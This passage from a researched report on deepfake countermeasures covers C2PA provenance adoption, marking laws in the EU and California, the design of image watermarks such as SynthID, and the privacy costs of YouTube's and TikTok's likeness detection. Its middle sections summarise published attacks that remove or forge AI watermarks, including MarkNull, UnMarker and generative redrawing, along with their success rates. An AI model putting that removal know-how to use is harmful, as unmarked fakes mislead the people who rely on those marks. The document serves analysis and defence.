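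Most of the initiative's examples concern signing, where its case is good. Before the Pixel 10, a buyer who wanted every photo signed needed a specialised camera or app. Labelling also improved on four of five platforms in the five months between Indicator's audits. But the initiative gives no figure for how many records reach viewers, and the available measurements support RAND's view. In mid-2026, about one news image in 450 carried a manifest.

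Camera makers told PetaPixel in 2025 that they were waiting for news publishers to use the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it, which also slows adoption. PetaPixel saw the effect when it spent two weeks with a browser extension that displays C2PA records and found it "mostly useless" because practically no photos online had any. Google, however, signs every Pixel photo without waiting for publishers. On the publishing side, Britain's Government Communications service announced in October 2026 that it was trialling Content Credentials on its own material.

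### Who has a legal duty to mark

Legislators have begun to replace voluntary commitments with duties, mostly for AI companies. Veridian Software's *AI Transparency Is Becoming Law. Provenance Is the Bigger Opportunity* (2026) explains that the transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply to certain AI systems and content on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI must make its output identifiable in a machine-readable format. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, but Article 50 does not name C2PA. "Deployers", the people and organisations that use such systems professionally, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes.

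A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with Article 50. Masnick (2026) writes in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* that the rules forced Anthropic to watermark text from its models.

California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make, and offer a free tool that detects it. The legislature later moved the start date to 2 August 2026. On 12 August, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen companies, though the law may not cover all thirteen. It also reported fooling all but one of the detectors.

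Assembly Bill 853, the 2025 amendment that moved the date, also covers platforms and device makers. As passed, it requires large online platforms to detect and show standard provenance data from January 2027, and forbids them to knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in California must give users the option to record provenance data. The ban on stripping could matter most, because it would no longer be enough for a platform to label a file and then discard its provenance data.

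None of these duties effectively binds someone who runs an open model at home. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build in marking, and the Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover that article, so developers who release open-source systems must comply. But they have no control over copies on other people's computers. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so the person at home has no duty to disclose a deepfake. A fraudster working for profit might count as a professional user, but is unlikely to label the fake.

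Developers of open models also can't safely include a private C2PA signing key in the software, because anyone who downloaded it could sign with that key. Images that people generate with these models on their own computers will therefore usually have no trusted provenance record, even if the user never tried to remove one.

California's threshold of a million users also excludes a person generating pictures for themselves. Assembly Bill 853 is meant to limit the supply by forbidding websites that host models from knowingly offering generators that don't mark their output, starting in January 2027. It won't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and the three open-source video generators in DF26 were all available by March 2026.

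## Watermarks and the attacks on them

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act calls for robust marking, but signed records alone can hardly provide it while most platforms strip them. Several AI companies also put a watermark in their output. A C2PA manifest is metadata stored beside the picture in the file, while a watermark is in the pixels or the sound, so a screenshot of a watermarked picture usually still contains the watermark. Artifacts are in the pixels too, but they are side effects of generation that a detector has to discover, whereas a developer adds a watermark on purpose and builds a decoder to detect it.

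### Hiding and reading a message

The hidden message is a string of bits called the payload. It might identify the company that made the picture, or carry an identifier that leads to a stored C2PA record. An encoder writes the payload into the picture, and a decoder reads it without access to the unmarked original.

A simple scheme shows how this can work without visible changes. Suppose a picture has *N* pixels and the payload has *B* bits, so each bit gets *N*/*B* pixels. To record a 1, the encoder brightens some of those pixels and darkens others by *a* levels, following a secret pattern. To record a 0, it does the reverse. The decoder knows the pattern and adds up the differences. One pixel tells it almost nothing, because the picture's own variation, σ, is much larger than *a*. Over many pixels that variation largely averages out, and the signal exceeds the noise by a factor of

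*a*√(*N*/*B*)/σ.

Suppose a watermark stores 64 bits in a picture of 512 × 512 pixels by changing each pixel by one level on a scale of 0 to 255. If the pixel values typically vary by 20 levels, the signal for each bit is 3.2 times the noise, and the decoder misreads about one bit in 1,500, assuming the noise follows a bell curve. Halving the change to make the mark less visible lowers the ratio to 1.6, and the decoder then misreads one bit in 18. Storing 256 bits instead of 64 has the same effect, as does compression that doubles the noise. Designers therefore have to trade visibility, capacity and robustness against each other.

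Current encoders are neural networks that place the mark better than earlier methods did, but *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), from the Google DeepMind team behind the SynthID watermark, describes the same trade-off between resisting edits and staying invisible. In the paper's tests, StegaStamp, a 2020 scheme, often resisted edits best but also left the most visible flaws.

Some newer schemes put the watermark in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from, instead of altering a finished picture. The developer chooses noise that encodes a message, and the decoder later estimates that noise from the picture.

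### How many bits must match

A decoder will read 64 bits from any picture, marked or not. If there is no mark, each bit should agree with the expected payload half the time, like a coin toss. The probability that at least *k* of the 64 agree by chance is

P(*k*) = [C(64, *k*) + C(64, *k* + 1) + … + C(64, 64)] / 2⁶⁴,

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 64.

| Matching bits required | Chance that an unmarked picture passes |
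|---|---|
| 40 | 1 in 33 |
| 45 | 1 in 1,280 |
| 50 | 1 in 283,000 |
| 51 | 1 in 1,060,000 |

To keep the chance of a false match below one in a million, the decoder must require 51 bits, or 80%, to match. If it accepts any of 1,000 customers' payloads, that chance rises to nearly one in 1,000.

The same threshold determines how much damage a mark can take. If each bit still has a 90% chance of being right after an edit, 99.6% of marked pictures pass. At 80% about three in five pass, and at 60% fewer than one in 1,000. (These figures assume that errors in different bits are independent.)

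Longer payloads need a smaller share of matching bits. With 256 bits, a match of about 65% would be enough to limit false alarms to one in a million. Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, require only 147 of 256 bits (57%) for one scheme, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The bits from real decoders usually don't behave like fair coins. Gowal and colleagues therefore set the threshold by running the decoder on large collections of unmarked images, rather than relying on this kind of calculation.

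### SynthID

SynthID's encoder adds its mark after generation, so one system can work with every generator Google makes. Developers train the encoder and decoder together on randomly edited images, with a limit on how much the mark may change the picture. The decoder detects the mark separately from reading its payload.

Gowal and colleagues tested a version for outside partners, which stores 136 bits in an image of 512 × 512 pixels. They applied 30 everyday edits, such as cropping, rotation and compression, to 10,000 photographs. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks. With every edit at its strongest setting, it found 99.72%, compared with 83.37% for the next best scheme. These are excellent results for ordinary use, but the test did not include deliberate attempts to defeat the mark. A 0.1% false-alarm rate would also be too high for screening uploads, because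 a platform with 99,900 real uploads and 100 fakes would get about 100 false alarms.

Google opened its checking website to the public in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site reads SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. People can also check files in the Gemini app and Chrome. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Apple support is due soon. By May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026).

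The site gives one of two answers. "Watermark detected" means that an AI model using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. A real photograph could get this answer if the photographer used such a model to tidy up the sky. "Watermark not detected" means only that the decoder found no confident signal. Ruairi Robinson's video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt would presumably get this answer, because ByteDance, which made the generator, isn't one of the four companies. According to Google's guidance, as summarised by Rijo, heavy editing can weaken a mark, and the decoder can, very rarely, report one in a file that never had it.

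### Removal, forgery and what the attacker can see

A removal attack makes a decoder miss a watermark that was there, and a forgery attack makes it report one that the company never added. Someone removing a mark wants generated media to pass as unmarked, while a forger may want to discredit a real recording or blame a company for a picture its model didn't make.

How hard either attack is depends on what the attacker has access to. An attacker with no access to the decoder has only the marked pictures. One with access to a public checker can also test whether an altered picture still passes, and one who has the decoder itself can study how it reaches its answer. Having the same picture with and without the mark makes both attacks much easier. Google keeps its decoder private, and the website limits daily use and bans automated bulk checking. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security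 is impossible, so they concentrated on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

### The impossibility argument

Much of the early work on removal was about whether any watermark could resist a determined attacker. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) distinguish weak marks, which only have to survive a specified set of changes, from strong marks, which an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without significantly lowering the quality of the output. They prove that strong marks are impossible if two premises hold.

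One of Zhang and colleagues' premises is that the attacker can judge the quality of an output. They argue that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing one, so a model that can generate good output should also be able to grade it. In 2023 this worked better for text than for images, but they expected grading to become easier as models improved. The premise is hard to dispute for a single picture, since the attacker can look at it.

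The other premise is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of them can lead from the marked output to any other good output. After enough changes, the result no longer depends on the starting output or on the secret key behind the mark, so the decoder is no more likely to flag it than any unmarked picture. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the attacker would almost always succeed.

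The premise that a short path of small changes connects the good outputs is more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark also needs many good outputs to choose from, so a request with only one good answer can't be watermarked either. That is right, but the existence of many good pictures doesn't guarantee that small changes connect them, or that the path is short. The number of attempts in the theorem grows with the length of that path, and the theorem doesn't give the length for real images.

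Under the argument's definition, an attack succeeds if it produces an equally good response to the same request, even if the picture changes. The argument therefore seems stronger for invented scenes than for altered recordings. Somebody who wants an invented scene of a politician taking a bribe may not care if the room changes, but the person who altered David Taylor-Robinson's lecture needed his face and that stage, and so had much less freedom.

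Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on two image watermarks, using a public model somewhat weaker than the generators. Before the attack, the average chance that an unmarked image would score as high as a marked one was below two in 100,000 for both watermarks. After the attack, it was 5.9% for one and 20.6% for the other. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the originals only slightly better than the attacked images, by 0.09 and 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team called the image results preliminary.

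### From four schemes to SynthID

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, proved, more narrowly, that generative models can remove watermarks that change the pixels only slightly. These marks are vulnerable because a model that redraws the picture can easily make changes larger than the mark. They removed four such marks in experiments and suggested "semantic" marks, which alter the picture's content, as an alternative.

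A 2024 NeurIPS contest, "Erasing the Invisible", tested watermark removal more openly. The winners of two tracks report in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) that they removed marks while preserving visual quality, even in the track that gave attackers the least information. According to *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), the team that placed fifth out of 65 participants removed the marks from all 150 test images, with a quality-loss score of 0.130, where 0 means no loss. StegaStamp had accepted more visible flaws in exchange for robustness, but it evidently wasn't robust enough to prevent removal.

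UnMarker, a 2025 attack meant to work on any scheme, has a more mixed record. *DeMark* (2026) notes that UnMarker causes noticeable quality loss and can take five minutes per image. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares UnMarker with its own attack on nine schemes, using 100 images for each, and also tests SynthID on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3. Both attacks assume that the attacker has no access to the decoder. MarkNull also assumes that the attacker doesn't know which scheme is in use but can use a public image generator.

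| Treatment | Bits read correctly, eight schemes | Tree-Ring marks detected | SynthID marks lost | Quality of the SynthID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 100% | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 93.9% | 91% | – | – |
| UnMarker | 91.8% | 46% | 20 of 20 | 2.86 |
| MarkNull | 53.1% | 43% | 20 of 20 | 3.87 |
| MarkNull, fast version | 57.1% | 63% | 20 of 20 | 3.70 |

Tree-Ring is in a separate column because it has no payload, so its decoder can only detect whether a mark is present. The quality score combines several measures, and higher is better.

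On average, UnMarker damaged the eight payloads only slightly more than JPEG compression did. In the 64-bit example, a decoder that read 91.8% of the bits correctly would still recognise nearly every marked picture. MarkNull brought the average share of bits read correctly close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and also defeated marks in the generator's starting noise, which many earlier attacks had failed to do.

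Cao and colleagues tried nine attacks on 20 images marked with SynthID, and eight of the attacks removed the mark from every image. The mark survived the ninth in all 20, so Google's checker must have been able to read these marks before the attacks. The ninth was a weak attack of a kind that Gowal's team had specifically tested SynthID against. With only 20 images, an attack that works 86% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding on all of them. Even so, the result is bad for SynthID as a defence against determined attackers. Limits on the public checker wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because they never used it.

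Cao and colleagues attribute SynthID's vulnerability to adding the mark after generation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the UnMarker attack defeated SynthID but left every bit readable in DwtDct, another mark added after generation.

Video watermarks were no more resistant. In a test of two schemes, with 20 generated clips for each, MarkNull lowered the share of correctly decoded bits from 100% to 47% and 50%. It also lowered a visual quality score from 0.66 to 0.57 for one scheme and from 0.62 to 0.55 for the other. The clips had only 16 frames of 256 × 256 pixels, so a full-length video might give a decoder more data.

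### The designers' replies

A decoder's failure doesn't prove that the watermark is gone. One attack on the video scheme VideoMark left only 17% of the bits correct. Cao and colleagues point out that random guessing would get 50% right, so a defender could flip every bit and get about 83% right.

*PGID* (2026) found something similar in images. After a removal attack on several schemes, their usual decoders detected almost none of the marks, while an improved decoder detected nearly all of them. A company can improve its decoder in this way without changing pictures that people have already published. An attacker could aim the next attack at the new decoder, but the marks in pictures already in circulation would stay readable.

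Removal may also leave traces. Cao and colleagues built a detector for signs of their own attacks. It caught more than 90% of attacked pictures for one scheme with few false alarms, although the fast version's results overlapped more with ordinary marked pictures. This is artifact-based detection applied to an attack's traces instead of a generator's. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes changing the mark itself, combining two kinds of mark to defend against UnMarker.

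### Do better generators remove marks more easily?

Watermarks can be added whatever the quality of the generator. SynthID's encoder, for example, works on the output of a poor generator as well as a good one. However, an attacker can use a generator to redraw the picture, and whether the watermark survives depends on the quality of the attacker's model, which need not be the one that made the fake.

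Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*. They ran general-purpose image models, not adapted to the watermark, on 500 pictures marked with a scheme called PRC. The decoder's threshold allowed one false alarm in 100,000. The last column converts the paper's measure of image change into a typical change per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

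| Size of the attacker's model | Marks still detected | Typical change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion parameters | 87.8% | 17 levels |
| 2 billion | 26.2% | 13 levels |
| 6.6 billion | 0% | 16 levels |
| 12 billion | 25.8% | 10 levels |

The smallest and oldest model changed the pictures most and removed the fewest marks, while the 12-billion-parameter model changed them least and removed about three quarters. So the newer models didn't remove more marks simply by doing more damage to the pictures. Size alone doesn't determine the result either, since the 6.6-billion-parameter model did better than one almost twice as large. When the team gave a newer commercial model some of the pictures on which the largest open model had failed, the combined detection rate fell to 6%.

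VINE, a watermark designed to survive editing, held up much better. The largest open model left 87.8% of VINE's marks detectable. But a much simpler edit aimed at a weakness in VINE's design left only 6.6% detectable. Pleimling and colleagues also tried to train two protection methods to resist their attack by building it into them, but failed both times.

Better models don't necessarily remove watermarks when they edit an image. Lee and Cho tested eight watermarking schemes with five AI editing methods, making ordinary edits such as swapping an object or changing the style, without trying to remove the mark. At the main settings, seven schemes still had detection rates of 98.6% to 100% after one edit, while Tree-Ring's rate was 63% to 80%. Five edits in a row reduced Tree-Ring's rate to 6%, while five of the other schemes stayed at 100%.

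PRC was one of the seven, and at least 99.4% of its marks survived in Lee and Cho's test, although Pleimling and colleagues had removed most of the PRC marks in theirs. The detection threshold probably explains part of the difference. Lee and Cho allowed one false alarm in 100, a thousand times the rate in Pleimling's test, so a much weaker signal still counted as a mark. Lee and Cho also used editing methods that worked differently and had other aims. A platform that needs very few false alarms should expect results closer to Pleimling's.

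The premise therefore doesn't hold for watermark removal. Zhang and colleagues predicted in 2023 that growing capabilities would favour the attacker, and the PRC results mostly support this prediction. Designers can use better models too, as VINE's did, but they can't change the watermark in an image after it is published, so an attacker can wait for a newer model to remove it.

### What a mark still does

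Most people who share generated media don't try to remove its watermark. Suppose somebody makes a joke video with Google's generator, and a stranger crops it and reposts it as news. The signed record is probably gone after the first upload, but the watermark should survive the platform's compression and the cropping. The stranger is being dishonest, but may not know that the watermark exists or care enough to remove it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) finds that determined attackers can weaken watermarks, while ordinary editorial processing leaves them readable.

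Removal attacks may add less to the problem of unmarked synthetic media than one might expect from their success rates. Someone able to run such an attack can often run an open-source generator instead and avoid the watermark. The attacks matter most where a commercial generator can make something that open-source ones can't.

Finding a watermark is therefore useful evidence that a clip was generated, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it is real. Forgers can make detections less reliable by adding marks to real clips. Suppose a fact-checker receives 1,000 real clips and 1,000 generated ones, and a decoder finds marks in 600 of the generated clips and, by accident, in one real clip. More than 99.8% of the detections are right. If forgers add marks to 50 of the real clips, that falls to 92%. Forgers would also target the recordings they most want to discredit, such as a video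 of police violence.

*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that one leaked watermarked image is enough to forge a watermark in several existing schemes. The decoder ranked the forgeries above unmarked images almost every time (AUC of nearly 100%). *PGID* found that the usual decoders accepted nearly 100% of forged images, and its improved decoder lowered that rate. The schemes in these tests put the watermark in the generator's starting noise, so the results don't show that anyone can forge SynthID.

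SynthID's designers tried to prevent forgery by making each mark depend on its image, so a mark copied to another image shouldn't work. If someone does forge a mark on a genuine recording that has a camera signature, the watermark and the signature will disagree. *Authenticated Contradictions* is about such conflicts between a watermark and a C2PA record. The same conflict can arise when a photographer uses an AI tool on a signed picture, so a checker can't assume that either piece of evidence is forged.

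Gowal and colleagues suggest that the company also store a fingerprint of everything its models generate and accept a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. A forged mark on a police video would fail this check, because the company never generated that video. But, as with C2PA's repositories, false matches and storage costs grow with the collection, so the company would have to delete fingerprints after a time. It could then no longer confirm the marks on its older pictures this way.

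## What biometric monitoring and signed provenance cost in privacy

Likeness matching requires an operator to keep a description of somebody's face or voice, and a signed record helps only if it discloses something about where a file came from. Both reduce privacy to some extent, and the last premise of the claim is that people will accept the loss. YouTube has published enough about its likeness detection to show what that loss consists of.

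### YouTube's and TikTok's tools

To enrol, a person must be over 18 and own or manage a YouTube channel. They consent to biometric searching, then submit a government identity document and a short selfie video. YouTube makes a biometric template from the video and images of the person's face in their uploads. Verification can take up to five days.

After someone enrols, YouTube searches every new upload once for their face. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), it doesn't search older videos, so someone who enrols because of a fake already online won't find that fake with the tool. Enrolled people review their matches and can ask for removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright request if the video reuses their footage, or archive the match and leave the video up.

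Under its privacy guidelines, YouTube may refuse to remove a video. It considers whether the video is realistic and identifies the person it depicts, whether it has value as parody, satire or a matter of public interest, and whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate.

YouTube developed the tool with the talent agency CAA and named six channels as early testers in April 2025. On 21 October 2025 it began opening the tool to members of its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. It started a pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists on 10 March 2026, and in May extended the tool to all creators aged 18 or over. YouTube counts virtually any eligible user as a creator, according to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026), so the requirement to have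 a channel should exclude few adults.

Reports conflict on when voice matching began. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, described it on 24 September as an additional layer to make matches more accurate. Stout (2026), covering the same announcements in *Made on YouTube 2026*, wrote that voice matching would come later. On 4 December, YouTube began rolling out a separate tool that finds AI imitations of artists' singing, as its employee Waleed Diab announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026).

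On its help page, YouTube calls its deepfake detection tool experimental and says it misses some fakes and returns some genuine footage, but gives no error rates. In March 2026, YouTube said creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal over the previous year, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, described most of what the tool found as "fairly benign" or even good for the creators' business.

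That could mean harmful fakes of these creators were rare, most matches were genuine clips, or creators didn't expect YouTube to grant their requests. Outsiders can't tell unless YouTube publishes the number of matches and the share that were fake. The result may also not apply to politicians, since a fake that shows a candidate announcing their withdrawal can do more harm than one that brings a video blogger new viewers.

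TikTok was testing a similar tool for creators by July 2026 (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*). On 20 November the company announced a global launch for public figures, ahead of a series of European elections (CP24, 2026, *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally*). Politicians and accounts with large followings can use the tool. They verify their identity through a certified outside company (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*), and TikTok then notifies them of matches, which they can report to its moderators.

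### What the enrolled person gives up

YouTube keeps the selfie video, the person's full legal name and the template for up to three years after they last sign in. It deletes all three sooner if the person turns the feature off. Information from the identity document also goes into the person's payments profile, which they have to delete separately. If several people enrol through one channel, everyone authorised to review its matches can see each person's legal name next to the videos that show that person.

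YouTube doesn't tell an uploader who filed an ordinary privacy complaint. For likeness claims, however, it is changing its pages so that the uploader can see who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected, according to PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026). This matters most to people who perform under a pseudonym. They lose little if the page shows only a channel name, but a legal name could expose them to the person who made the fake.

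A breach could expose the template, the selfie video and the name together. In 2015 the US government's personnel office said that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, and in October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity photos. TikTok's use of an outside company keeps the identity check away from the platform, but it also means that one more organisation holds data that could be exposed.

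The harm from a leaked template depends on whom it describes. Anyone can compute a famous YouTuber's template from thousands of public videos, so a leak of the template alone would reveal little new information. A leaked template of a private person with few pictures online could let a stranger search for them in other people's photos. Private people also have to enroll separately on every platform where a fake might appear. If each of five platforms had a 1% chance of a breach each year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 4.9%.

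### The dispute over training

In December 2025 CNBC reported that Google's privacy policy also seemed to let the company train AI models on creators' biometric data. Experts pointed to wording that allows training on public content, "including biometric information", according to Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI*. YouTube replied that it had never trained models on the data it collects for likeness detection. It had no plans to change the policy, but said it was considering clearer wording in the product.

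The dispute was about what Google could do, since the experts offered no evidence that it had trained on the data. A selfie video submitted for an identity check also probably does not count as "public content". But people whose templates may stay on file for years have good reason to care about what the policy permits as well as what the company does today.

When YouTube extended the tool to politicians and journalists in March 2026, it said it used the setup data only to verify identity and run the tool, not to train Google's generative models, according to PPC Land's *YouTube expands likeness detection to politicians and journalists*. On its help page, YouTube adds the qualification "without your consent". A separate, optional checkbox lets YouTube use face and voice templates to improve likeness detection. People can withdraw that permission, but doing so wouldn't by itself remove what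 a model had already learned.

The data could also have new uses besides training. YouTube told journalists that it was considering letting people earn money from videos that contain their likeness, as copyright owners already can with its Content ID system. Some creators would welcome that, but a database that people joined for protection would then also help to sell their faces.

### People who never enrolled

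YouTube's software has to examine the other faces in a video to find an enrolled one. The company acknowledges that these include children's faces. It discards the scans of faces that don't match and says the tool can't identify anyone who hasn't enrolled.

Once one person enrols, YouTube has to look for faces in every new upload, and each further enrolment adds only another comparison. That person's consent can't cover the scan, because most of the people it affects are strangers to them. According to PPC Land, setting a video to private or unlisted doesn't prevent a likeness claim, so the scan evidently reaches some videos that their owners never published.

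Wrong matches become more likely as more people enrol. If the software confuses two strangers once in 100 million comparisons and a million people have enrolled, about one bystander's face in 100 would match somebody by mistake. With 100 million people enrolled, each bystander's face would produce one wrong match on average. A wrong match could put someone's holiday video in a stranger's review list.

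YouTube's statement that it can't identify other people is true only because its database, as described, holds templates of consenting adults alone. The system would need very little alteration to search for people who had not consented. If YouTube, or a government with power over it, added a dissident's template, the same software would search every new upload for that person. Nothing in the published description suggests that this has happened.

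### What the law requires

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". Exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has manifestly made public, and processing that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest. A template made from a photograph to recognise the person in it is biometric data, but the photograph doesn't count as biometric data merely because it shows a face.

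YouTube relies on consent for people who enrol and on "legitimate interests" for everyone else whose face it scans. Under the GDPR, legitimate interests can justify processing ordinary personal data (Article 6), but not processing biometric data to identify someone (Article 9). YouTube's position therefore works only if scanning a bystander's face doesn't count as processing biometric data to identify that bystander.

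One can reasonably argue that it doesn't count, because YouTube never learns who the bystander is and keeps nothing, but European regulators have taken a stricter view of a very similar case. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video surveillance give the example of a hotel whose cameras recognise important guests who have agreed to it. The Board considers the system unlawful unless all the other guests whose faces the cameras check have also consented. In 2019 an English court, applying separate rules for law enforcement, similarly held that police were processing passers-by's sensitive data when cameras compared their faces with a watchlist, even though the system deleted non-matches almost at once.

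On this reading, YouTube would need either a specific law allowing the scan or consent from everybody in every upload, which is impossible in practice. A court might still distinguish a hotel lobby from a video that somebody chose to upload, though the people in the background are often not the ones who uploaded it.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 applies to private organisations that collect voiceprints or scans of face geometry. They must tell the person in writing what they are collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be electronic. They can't sell the data. They must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once its purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last interaction with them, whichever comes first. YouTube's limit of three years after the last sign-in closely resembles this rule.

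People can sue under the Illinois act without showing harm beyond the violation itself. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, but a million successful claimants at $1,000 each would still cost a company $1 billion.

In 2024 a US appeals court considered whether this act protects bystanders. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook turned each face in a photo into a string of numbers, compared it with the templates of users who had the feature switched on, and deleted the string if there was no match. The court agreed that the act protects people who don't use Facebook, but it ruled against Zellmer because the temporary numbers could not identify anyone and so weren't biometric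 data under the act.

That reasoning would favour YouTube, whose search appears to work much the same way. But it comes from a federal court interpreting Illinois law, and the state's own courts could disagree. The same scan may well be lawful in Illinois but unlawful in Europe.

### Parody and criticism

A search for generated videos of a politician will find satire along with fraud. Since August 2026 an enrolled person's match can lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. According to PPC Land, the uploader can only accept the claim or dispute it, and YouTube is adding four grounds for a dispute: 

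- the person gave explicit consent
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
- nobody altered the video or made it with AI
- the person doesn't appear in it

The last two grounds cover cases where a claim mistakenly targets genuine footage or a lookalike. YouTube may penalise a channel for a copyright violation but doesn't for a likeness claim, so after a mistaken claim the uploader loses one video but keeps the account. Labelling a video as AI-generated doesn't protect it from a claim.

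A slow review may do more harm than the final decision. Suppose a comedian posts a generated sketch of a minister four days before an election, and the minister files a claim. If YouTube blocks the video and takes a week to decide that it is satire, the comedian wins the dispute after the election. YouTube's August announcement set no deadline for reviews. It also didn't give the share of disputes that succeed, so outsiders can't tell how often public figures use the tool against critics.

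### Cheaper ways to match

Deleting scans that don't match is the simplest way to limit bystanders' loss of privacy, and YouTube says it does this immediately. Nobody can search deleted scans later, but bystanders are still scanned, and the public has to trust that YouTube does delete them.

Matching on the device works well for unlocking a phone. Apple's Face ID keeps the owner's template on the phone and compares it only with the face in front of the camera. Searching a platform is harder because the template and the uploads start in different places. If YouTube sent the templates to uploaders' phones, some would go to people who make fakes. If it instead sent numerical descriptions of the uploaded faces to the enrolled people, it would spread bystanders' data much more widely. Each enrolled person would also have to download about 20 gigabytes a day, assuming ten million faces at 512 four-byte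 numbers each. YouTube keeps its templates in an internal database, so it evidently hasn't adopted either design.

Researchers have also looked for ways to make a stolen template replaceable. Ratha, Connell and Bolle proposed "cancelable" biometrics in 2001. In a simple version, the operator multiplies each embedding by a secret rotation *R* before storing it. A rotation preserves similarity, because

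(*Rx*) · (*Ry*) = *x* · *y*

for any two embeddings *x* and *y*. The operator can therefore match rotated faces as accurately as the originals. If the database leaks, the operator picks a new rotation and makes new templates. A thief who obtains *R* as well can reverse it, so the operator has to store the secret somewhere else. Homomorphic encryption offers stronger protection by letting a server compute similarity scores without decrypting the templates, but it needs far more computing power, which matters when every upload has to go through it. YouTube's help page describes neither technique.

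An operator could also scan fewer videos by searching for enrolled faces only in uploads that carry an AI watermark, that an artifact detector has flagged, or that have reached a certain number of views. Bystanders in most home videos would then not be scanned. But the search would miss any fake that the filter missed, so an identity check meant to make up for weak artifact detection would have the same weaknesses.

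### What a signed record can reveal

Provenance can expose the person behind the camera, even though it doesn't need a template of anyone's face. *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* examines this risk through seven scenarios. The human rights group WITNESS launched the report in Geneva in July 2026, and about thirty experts reviewed it, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming trust together* (2026). WITNESS groups the dangers into misuse of regulation, capture of the system's architecture, and mistakes in implementation. The group doesn't oppose the standard, and it helped to lead C2PA's own task force on threats and harms.

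Masnick (2026) quotes a scenario about a documentary film-maker whose editing software supports C2PA. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the option to stop this is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition, and sends the clip to a press freedom group, believing she is anonymous, but the file includes her name.

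This can happen without anyone breaking or misusing C2PA. The identity assertion that names her is optional, but the company that sets the default decides how easily she can leave it out. The scenarios show how exposure could happen, not how often it does. Ordinary metadata has exposed people before, however. WITNESS cites the software entrepreneur John McAfee, who was hiding from the police in 2012 when the coordinates in a published photograph revealed his location. Signed coordinates would be harder to dispute, because a checker could confirm that nobody had changed them since the signing.

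Removing the name may not be enough to keep a photographer anonymous. WITNESS describes a state that collects an activist photographer's records over several months and maps their movements from times, places and device identifiers, none of which is sensitive alone. Research on phone records makes this plausible. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of 1.5 million, and a photographer's published work could easily provide that many.

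People who check provenance records may expose themselves too. If a picture's record has been stripped and a viewer's software looks it up in an online repository, the repository's operator can log who asked about which picture. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights* summarises a WITNESS scenario in which someone could lose a job opportunity for having verified content that a government disliked.

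WITNESS also worries that a government could pass a law requiring journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry a verified record. This wouldn't require any change to the C2PA standard. WITNESS thinks the more likely problem in the near term may be a well-meaning regulator who requires C2PA without understanding its privacy risks. In January 2026, WITNESS (2026) asked the EU to limit any user data in provenance records to what is strictly necessary.

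### How far C2PA allows anonymity

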